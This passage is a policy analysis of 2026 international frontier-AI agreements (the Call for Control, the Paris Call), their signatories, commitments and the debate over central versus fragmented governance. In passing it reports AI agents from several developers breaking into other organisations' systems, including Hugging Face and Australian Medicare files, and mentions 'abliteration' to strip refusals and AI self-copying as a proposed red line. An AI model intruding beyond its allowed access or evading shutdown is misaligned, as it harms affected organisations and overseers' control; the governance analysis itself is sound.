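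UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call for Control on the day of its launch, according to The Straits Times. A day later, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Counts of the signatories differ slightly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names. Two are Finnish, because the president and the prime minister both signed, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes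 frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, probably because it counts Finland twice. The text stayed open for endorsement, so the list shows the signatories as of 21 September.

Von der Leyen's signature carries more weight than the others because the Commission can already demand access to a model and fine its developer. Most of the other signatories are asking for protections they could not enforce themselves. The signatories' enthusiasm also varied. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when reporters asked his AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI.

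### Who signed the Paris Call

About fifty people took part in the meeting that Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the French presidency's list of participants. It includes the leaders of eight other countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and officials from the UN and the OECD, but nobody from the EU's institutions.

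The Dutch and Canadian governments published different lists of who then signed. The figure of nine leaders and nine companies comes from Government.nl. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the list from the Canadian prime minister's office.

| Signatories | Dutch list | Canadian list |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
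| Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Yes | Yes |
| Sakana AI | No | Yes |
| Four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri | No | Yes |

The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly the host and the eight countries at the meeting, so officials in The Hague may have assumed that everyone present had signed. Stanciuc and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* both count six states and ten companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan among the endorsers, but the British and Japanese announcements, as summarised in Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), were less definite. Downing Street confirmed that Prime Minister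 Andy Burnham had taken part, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Stubb, by contrast, confirmed Finland's support for the declaration.

Six states and nine companies are therefore certain, Sakana AI is very likely, and the other three states are doubtful. The text remains open to new signatories.

Of the six states whose participation is certain, only France had not already signed the Call for Control. The Paris meeting mainly added companies, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July.

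### What the signatories promised

The Paris Call has three main commitments, and each mixes firm promises with weaker language.

| Commitment | Promised outright | Only recognised as valuable or important | Conditional or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Establish a framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The role that the Network "can play" in making methods and results comparable | The repository "could" include test protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results |
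| Accountability | Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, build shutdown mechanisms and work on governance with independent oversight | Clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage; the risk of people removing safeguards; continuous risk management inside companies | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
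| Incident alerts | Share information and set up reporting and early warning, in general terms; governments offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Classifying incidents in the same way; sharing timely information about serious ones | Whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what it would cover |

The shutdown promise is the most direct response to the summer's incidents. It applies during training and internal use, where the reach of the EU AI Act is uncertain. But developers promise only to be able to stop a model, and they don't say when they would. The Seoul commitments were stronger because they specified when a company should stop. A shutdown mechanism also works only if someone knows something is wrong, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had announced it.

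The mechanisms cover only operations within the developer's control. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall open weights that others have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge a related danger in "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They agree that the risk needs attention but promise no specific action.

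The promise of "strict compliance" requires more or less depending on the standards that national authorities have laid down. The United States has no federal safety standards that bind developers, so the promise adds little for OpenAI or Anthropic at home. The EU's AI Office is not a national authority, so the promise does not directly cover its requirements. A French or Dutch authority could "recognise" the EU's Code of Practice as its standard, and the promise would then require compliance with the Code, but the signatories did not commit any authority to doing so.

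A developer's support for independent evaluators has to be appropriate and proportionate, and also "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could describe that as its existing practice.

The third commitment becomes weaker as it becomes more specific. The signatories are "committed" to early warning in general, but they only recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism for international cooperation would help.

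Some public accounts made the declaration sound firmer than it was. In ABC Color's summary of the French presidency's statement, policymakers committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, but in the declaration they only "recognize the need" for this. Macron said he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but Bessent was in the meeting and his government did not sign.

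The repository and the whistleblower channels are the easiest promises for an outsider to check, because the only question is whether they exist. The repository could also be useful, as Global News suggests that test results in a standard format would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. But the signatories set no deadline for either promise, chose no one to run the repository and arranged no meeting to review progress.

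### The bodies the Paris Call builds on

The signatories say that earlier efforts "laid the groundwork" for their cooperation, and they name five: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7's AI meeting at Evian in June, the Security Council's meeting on 23 September and the Call for Control. They also name the Network, in the commitment on evaluation. The declaration does not mention the EU AI Act, the Code of Practice or the AI Office. It also leaves out the three AI summits other than Seoul, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel.

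The Act may be missing from the declaration because Macron wanted signatures from outside the EU. Canada is not bound by EU law, and Washington objects to the EU's digital rules. The signatories agree on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which both supporters and critics of the Act could endorse. Macron was more explicit in an interview with Les Echos, quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), where he said France would promote European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to follow it. This is close to the Brussels effect as a deliberate policy, but the declaration includes none of it.

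The omission matters in practice because signatories who want to classify incidents in the same way could start from the Code's deadlines and definitions, which Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI already follow. The phrase "existing reporting arrangements" allows this but does not require it.

The Network is the most likely link between the Paris Call and EU enforcement, since the AI Office belongs to it. But of the six states that certainly signed the Call, only Canada and France are members of the Network themselves. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU, while Bahrain and Norway have no seat. So most of the governments that promised a common framework do not themselves write the methods it is supposed to use. Five of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

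The Paris signatories also cite the Call for Control but ask for less. The Call for Control called for testing before release and sufficient access for evaluators, and the Paris promise on evaluation includes neither. The Paris Call also replaces the proposed international institution with a possible cooperation mechanism and drops the capability thresholds. However, developers signed it, and it adds shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels that the leaders had not asked for in September.

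### Missing: the United States, China, Google and Meta

Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" fits the Call for Control better than the Paris Call, which creates no international body and leaves oversight to national authorities. Washington may still have disliked the Paris Call for praising the earlier text. The American absence weakens several of the governments' promises. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could report a risk through a Canadian channel, but Canadian law would probably not stop her employer from dismissing her. The White House showed in September that it could hold up British access to American models, and a developer's promise to support evaluators "as appropriate" would not prevent it from doing so again.

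No Chinese company signed either, although Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai had made the Seoul commitments. Nobody from China appears on the French list of participants, so there may have been little chance to persuade them.

Stanciuc and BetaKit both report that Google and Meta did not sign, but neither source gives a reason. Not signing makes less difference to Google's duties than to Meta's, because Google signed the EU's Code, whose commitments go further. Meta refused to sign the Code, so the Paris Call would have been a new promise for it. Meta has also released open-weight models, and the passage on removing safeguards is directly relevant to them. Both companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and neither company is part of the promised exchange of warnings.

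### The dispute over shared limits

CeSIA, the French group that complained the text lacks teeth, has long wanted shared risk limits as well as penalties. Stanciuc's report highlights the lack of such limits. In September 2025 CeSIA helped launch an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", which are binding and verifiable bans. According to Génération-NT's *IA hors de contrôle*, the examples included AI that launches nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself without human control. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA argued that nations that cannot agree on what to do with AI should at least agree on what it must never do.

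The criticism identifies a real gap. Suppose the common framework works and two developers get the same bad result on the same test for self-copying. One stops work on its model and the other releases its model after adding a filter. Both could have kept every promise in the Paris Call if they disclosed the risk and could shut the model down. Comparable measurements would let the public see the difference between the two companies, but the signatories have not agreed which one acted wrongly.

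But shared limits would be harder to agree than CeSIA's slogan suggests. A ban on uncontrolled self-copying needs a definition of control and a test that different laboratories can repeat, and the Network's members have struggled to get matching scores on much simpler tasks. A limit on nuclear command would need the nuclear powers to take part, and of the six certain signatories only France has nuclear weapons. These difficulties are a reason to begin with one or two narrow limits rather than leave limits out altogether.

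Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, has a different objection. He told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He would presumably object to a list of unenforced red lines for the same reason.

The organisers argue that the Paris Call brings together, for the first time, companies' commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That claim is slightly overstated, given the Seoul commitments. The Call is new in that governments and developers signed the same document and each accepted tasks in it. That could matter for incident alerts, which need companies to report and governments to pass the reports on. Macron also described the work as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI, so in his view the missing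 parts can come later.

Around the same time, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were due to adopt a separate, stricter charter on AI and children. Macron said they would accept the principle of outside audits and certification before a model reaches children. The Paris Call has no certification requirement, even for models that might help someone build a weapon.

### The British plan for the G20

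Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during that year, and after the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of UK AISI and promised to put AI at the forefront of the agenda. The G20 would bring in the governments that were missing in Paris. Five countries that signed the Call for Control (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) are also G20 members, so Britain would have some allies for a stronger text.

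It would start from an awkward position, because it did not sign the Call for Control and may not have signed the Paris Call. G20 declarations also need every member's agreement. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it required nothing of them. Given Trump's stance at the General Assembly, a G20 declaration limiting what models may do would probably fail.

A common definition of a serious incident looks more achievable. The United States and China need one for the channel they agreed in September, the Paris signatories have recognised the value of a shared classification, and the EU already has a working version in the Code.

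## One regime, several, or none: the arguments

The Call for Control asked governments to explore a new international institution for frontier AI. Whether they need one depends partly on how well existing arrangements fit together, and writers on AI governance disagree about that. Some see a division of labour, and others see a regime complex, in which institutions overlap and nobody is in charge. Advocates of a central body think the overlap does harm. Sceptics think the design hardly matters while the United States and China refuse to accept binding rules.

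### A division of labour

On the most hopeful view, the summits decide what deserves attention, the institutes measure it and the EU enforces the result. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a related case for spreading AI governance across a network of institutions. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. Schmitt (2022), in *Mapping global AI governance*, saw the contours of a "nascent regime" before the first summit.

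The history of the safety frameworks fits this view well. Companies promised them in Seoul, METR compared them, and about fourteen months after the summit the EU's Code turned them into documents that a regulator reads. But this is one case, and nobody had assigned the roles. The AI Office doesn't have to look at an institute's results, and a new summit host doesn't have to follow up on promises made at the last summit.

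Article 78 of the AI Act permits some of the missing exchanges but doesn't require them. As Herbosch notes, EU regulators could use it to pass incident information to their American counterparts, who could then act on reports that American law doesn't mandate.

### A regime complex

Political scientists at Stockholm University have done much to establish the view that AI has a regime complex. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research agenda that separated mapping the field from judging it. Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, argued that no central regulator had emerged, only a variety of new and partly overlapping arrangements. His later handbook chapter, *The AI governance regime complex* (2026), describes the field in the same way. In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment observed that few analysts had explicitly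 used the term "regime complex" for AI, but by June 2026 it was standard.

The main mapping of AI governance institutions is a 2025 working paper by Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence*. According to Guey and colleagues, the paper codes more than a hundred institutions and finds that they have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only weakly in function.

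Weak differentiation between institutions is evidence against the division-of-labour view, because specialised institutions would differ more clearly in what they do. It is weaker evidence against a division of labour among the three parts, since a summit, a testing institute and a regulator that can impose fines plainly do different work. The mapping also ends before the newest bodies appeared.

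Guey and colleagues think the newer bodies are changing the structure. They borrow the term "competitive regime creation" from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, who use it for cases where dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones. They also rated their fifteen instruments from 0 to 2 on how much each emphasises closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments scored 2, while six of the other seven did. They conclude that a second pole is forming, with WAICO as its first organisation.

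If they are right, even "regime complex" may come to overstate how connected the parts are, because the parts of a complex influence one another and two poles might not. It is too early to tell. One sign of influence would be if WAICO's members together won changes at the UN's Global Dialogue in 2027.

### Fragmentation as the problem

Zeng and colleagues, who want a system centred on the UN, blame four things for the weakness of current arrangements: unpredictable technology, unequal development, unclear accountability among many actors, and geopolitical rivalry. A central body could probably help with accountability, and it could give poorer countries a seat. It wouldn't make the technology predictable, and rivalry is as likely to stop countries from creating such a body as the body is to end the rivalry.

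As evidence of urgency, they cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on the OECD's monitor. That number needs caution, because Schwab and colleagues cite another tracker, the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024. The two counts differ by a factor of more than thirty, so they can't be measuring the same thing. This is a fair argument for a common definition of an incident, which governments could agree on without a central body.

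The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* takes the opposite view and advises readers to embrace fragmentation. It describes 2025 as the year when debate moved from the ideal of coherence across borders to the reality of separate rules, and warns that anyone waiting for summits to deliver global governance may wait a long time. The forecast has held up, but the advice suits some countries better than others. The EU can question a developer under its own law, whereas Australia learned only 84 days later that its Medicare files had been accessed.

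### A club without Washington and Beijing

According to a review by Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. The review also reports a broader argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that meaningful coordination is blocked as long as private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments and institutions can't enforce anything. Chatham House expects this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

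The summer of 2026 was a small test of that forecast. AI agents crossed borders, and governments turned to existing institutions, for instance by naming the Network in the Paris Call, but they agreed on nothing binding. The incidents may have been too minor to count as a crisis, or a crisis may do less than Chatham House hopes.

"Club" is a fair name for the Network and for the Paris Call, but it understates the reach of the AI Act, which binds American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe whether or not their governments approve. The sceptics' case is stronger for models that nobody sells in Europe.

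*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives a different answer, based on a study of South Korea, Singapore and India as "swing states" between competing regimes. It argues that because the inner workings of AI models are opaque, authority shifts from technical explanation to certification, auditing and disclosure, which a country can carry out even if it has no frontier developer. The paper describes three strategies: delaying and hedging, aligning selectively with different sides, and mediating between the regimes' norms.

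Singapore's record supports the argument best. It ran much of the Network's joint testing and signed both the Call for Control and the American-led San Francisco Declaration. India persuaded the United States and China to endorse the same text in New Delhi, but that text no longer covered the difficult subjects. Brokers seem to achieve more by supplying testing methods than by collecting signatures.

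### Centralisation, criterion by criterion

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of other international regimes. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is near the centralised end of this scale and the environment near the fragmented end. The safety institutes, the AI Act and the summits all came later, so events have since tested much of the paper's reasoning.

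**Power.** A central body can have authority that scattered ones lack. World Trade Organization rules are so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Without such authority, regimes can contradict each other for decades. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments took nearly thirty years to fix this. A smaller conflict arose over AI in September 2026, when the White House asked two developers to withhold new models that they would normally have let UK AISI test. No institution could decide which arrangement prevailed, and the models were withheld until the White House relented.

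**Efficiency and participation.** Cihon and colleagues also argue that centralisation would be more efficient and make it easier to take part. Separate bodies each need a secretariat and scarce technical experts, and poorer states and civil society groups can't afford to attend every meeting. The Council of Europe's convention supports the point about participation. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, of which five were Latin American and the rest high-income OECD members. None came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was finished. Cost can't fully explain these absences, though, because 89 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

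Past trade talks suggest that smaller groups reach agreement faster. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree tariff cuts of 26% in 1947. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree cuts of 38%.

The record in AI is more mixed. Britain and the United States announced their institutes within a week of each other, and the Network followed six months after the Seoul statement. Even with an existing legislature, the EU took five years to get from a proposed AI Act to enforcement powers over model providers. But China turned WAICO from a proposal into an agreement among 29 countries in under a year. Countries can evidently found an organisation quickly if they don't first have to agree on what it will require of its members.

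A central institution may also be brittle. It might be captured by industry, fail to adapt, or fail publicly and discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised system fails in this way only if all its parts fail at once.

Having several institutions is reassuring only if they fail independently, and in 2026 they did not. The American government reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. It also delayed UK AISI's access to new models, and its export controls delayed testing by the EU's cybersecurity agency. All three institutions test models from the same companies, and those companies answer to one government. The Commission's power to demand information held up better, because it rests on law and on the companies' wish to sell in Europe.

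**Breadth against depth.** A treaty rarely has both many members and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement of 2015 so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. Later AI summits have likewise produced statements with more signatories and fewer promises. National laws show a similar pattern. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have at least one provision in each of four areas, including risk assessment and incident reporting, but only five have more than one in each.

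Cihon and colleagues suggest "critical mass" agreements, in which governments would split a large package into narrow deals so that a powerful state could accept some and refuse others. The US-China incident channel is roughly such a deal, though it is a political promise and covers only two countries.

When several bodies cover one subject, governments can pick the one that suits them, which is called forum shopping. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the trade system, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners used a change of forum to win the treaty banning landmines. Cihon and colleagues therefore thought forum shopping could help or hurt.

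Forum shopping over AI has gone in both directions. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States vetoed it at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD, a smaller forum than the UN. Supporters of a panel got one by changing forum again in 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel over American opposition. Companies also choose between forums, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU's Code and later signed the White House accord.

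**Coordination.** Scattered bodies sometimes organise themselves. Trade agreements, for example, came together in the World Trade Organization after several decades. Nobody could know in 2020 whether AI governance would do the same, so Cihon and colleagues recommended monitoring three things: whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether they take steps to complement one another, and whether they fill gaps unprompted. Gap-filling looks weakest. After a summer of incidents, the Paris signatories only recognised the value of exploring a mechanism for warning one another.

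The paper argued that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

### Do the texts share aims?

Cihon and colleagues also suggested using language-processing software to compare different bodies' documents. In 2026 Golpayegani and colleagues did something similar, although they were studying what international bodies mean by successful AI.

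The study covers 13 documents from 2018 to August 2025. Eight, including the AI Act and the Code of Practice, came from EU bodies, and the other five came from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher read six of the documents and marked the important concepts in each. A program called BERTopic then sorted the sentences of every document into topics, which two team members labelled.

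| Method | Concepts or topics found | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Reading six documents | 75 concepts | 18 appear in all six |
| Software, all 13 documents | 100 topics in EU texts, 58 in the others | 26 appear in both groups |

Of the topics in the non-EU texts, 45% also appear in the EU's, but only 26% of the EU's topics appear in the non-EU texts.

The documents share the broad beliefs that trustworthy AI is achievable, that many kinds of participant should help to govern it, and that its benefits depend on protection against harm. They differ on who should govern AI, and in particular on how far companies should regulate themselves. The EU's texts moved from ethics towards risk management and compliance, while the other bodies write more about sustainable development and global cooperation. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the problem as "same terminology, different values", because words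 such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" stand for different commitments in different texts.

In Krasner's terms, this is decent evidence of very general shared principles and of disagreement about norms. It is little help in judging the safety institutes, the EU AI Act and the summits together, because the sample has no summit declaration, nothing from a safety institute, and no American or Chinese text. Counting concepts also has limits, because two documents can both discuss privacy and call for opposite policies. The write-up also has a slip, since the method section lists a UN report among the six documents read by hand, but the results show the Council of Europe's convention instead.

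A larger project at Cambridge had more hopeful results. The Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. Its researchers describe "different approaches, shared priorities", although they say the prevailing narrative had led them to expect institutions to split along geopolitical lines. The two results are compatible, since governments can agree on which problems matter and still disagree about who should have power over them.

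Golpayegani and colleagues recommend shared vocabularies that computers can read, so that a term means the same thing in every framework. This would take little effort and would help most with incident reports. For contested words, it would mainly make the disagreement easier to see.

### What a new international body would need

Proposals for a central body usually borrow a model from another field, and the Carnegie Endowment complained in 2024 that their advocates seldom examined the comparison in detail. One way to do so is to ask what each design would take from existing institutions.

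| Model | Job in AI | Available now | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspection agency | Check that developers keep within agreed limits | The institutes' testers; the EU's power to demand access | Agreed limits; American and Chinese consent |
| Financial standards board | Write minimum standards for national regulators to apply | The Network's guidance; the EU's Code | Regulators with power over developers in most countries |
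| Trade court | Settle conflicts between national rules | Very little | International rules to interpret |
| Climate science panel | Summarise research | The UN panel; the International AI Safety Report | Only coordination between the two |
| Nuclear accident notification | Warn countries that an incident may affect | The Code's deadlines; the US-China channel | Duties on companies to tell their own governments |

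The best-known proposal is an inspection agency, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported. Nuclear inspectors track a physical material, and AI has no close equivalent. Computing power comes nearest, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it and few companies supply the chips. Inspectors could check declared training runs against a threshold, if governments first chose between the EU's 10^25 operations and the 10^26 used in South Korea and California. They couldn't track finished models the same way, because anyone with the weights can copy them.

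If inspectors also tested what models can do, they would have the same measurement problem as the Network. Its members once got reading scores more than nine points apart from the same model, though no one had made a mistake. Researchers can accept that difference, but a government facing sanctions over the result would dispute it.

Zeng and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with technical assistance. An AI agency could likewise offer training and computing power to countries that accepted its rules. This would give the governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration a reason to join, but it would offer little to the United States or China.

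A standards board like the Basel Committee asks less of governments, but Basel's members already supervise banks at home. Of the Network's ten members, only the EU sends a body that can act on a bad test result, so most of the others would have to pass laws before a board could achieve much. A board might still be useful to the US government, because six American companies have promised under the White House accord to accept outside auditors, who will need standards to audit against.

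An agreement to notify other states of AI incidents may be the most realistic place to start. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to tell others at once about a nuclear accident whose radiation may affect them. Chatham House expects AI to follow the same sequence, with a crisis first and then an agreement that builds on existing bodies. Such an agreement would need no inspectors and no agreed limit on what models may do. Like the US-China channel, though, it would need a domestic duty on companies to report incidents to their own government. If it had been in force in August 2026, the US could have warned Australia about the Medicare files only if OpenAI had chosen to report the access.
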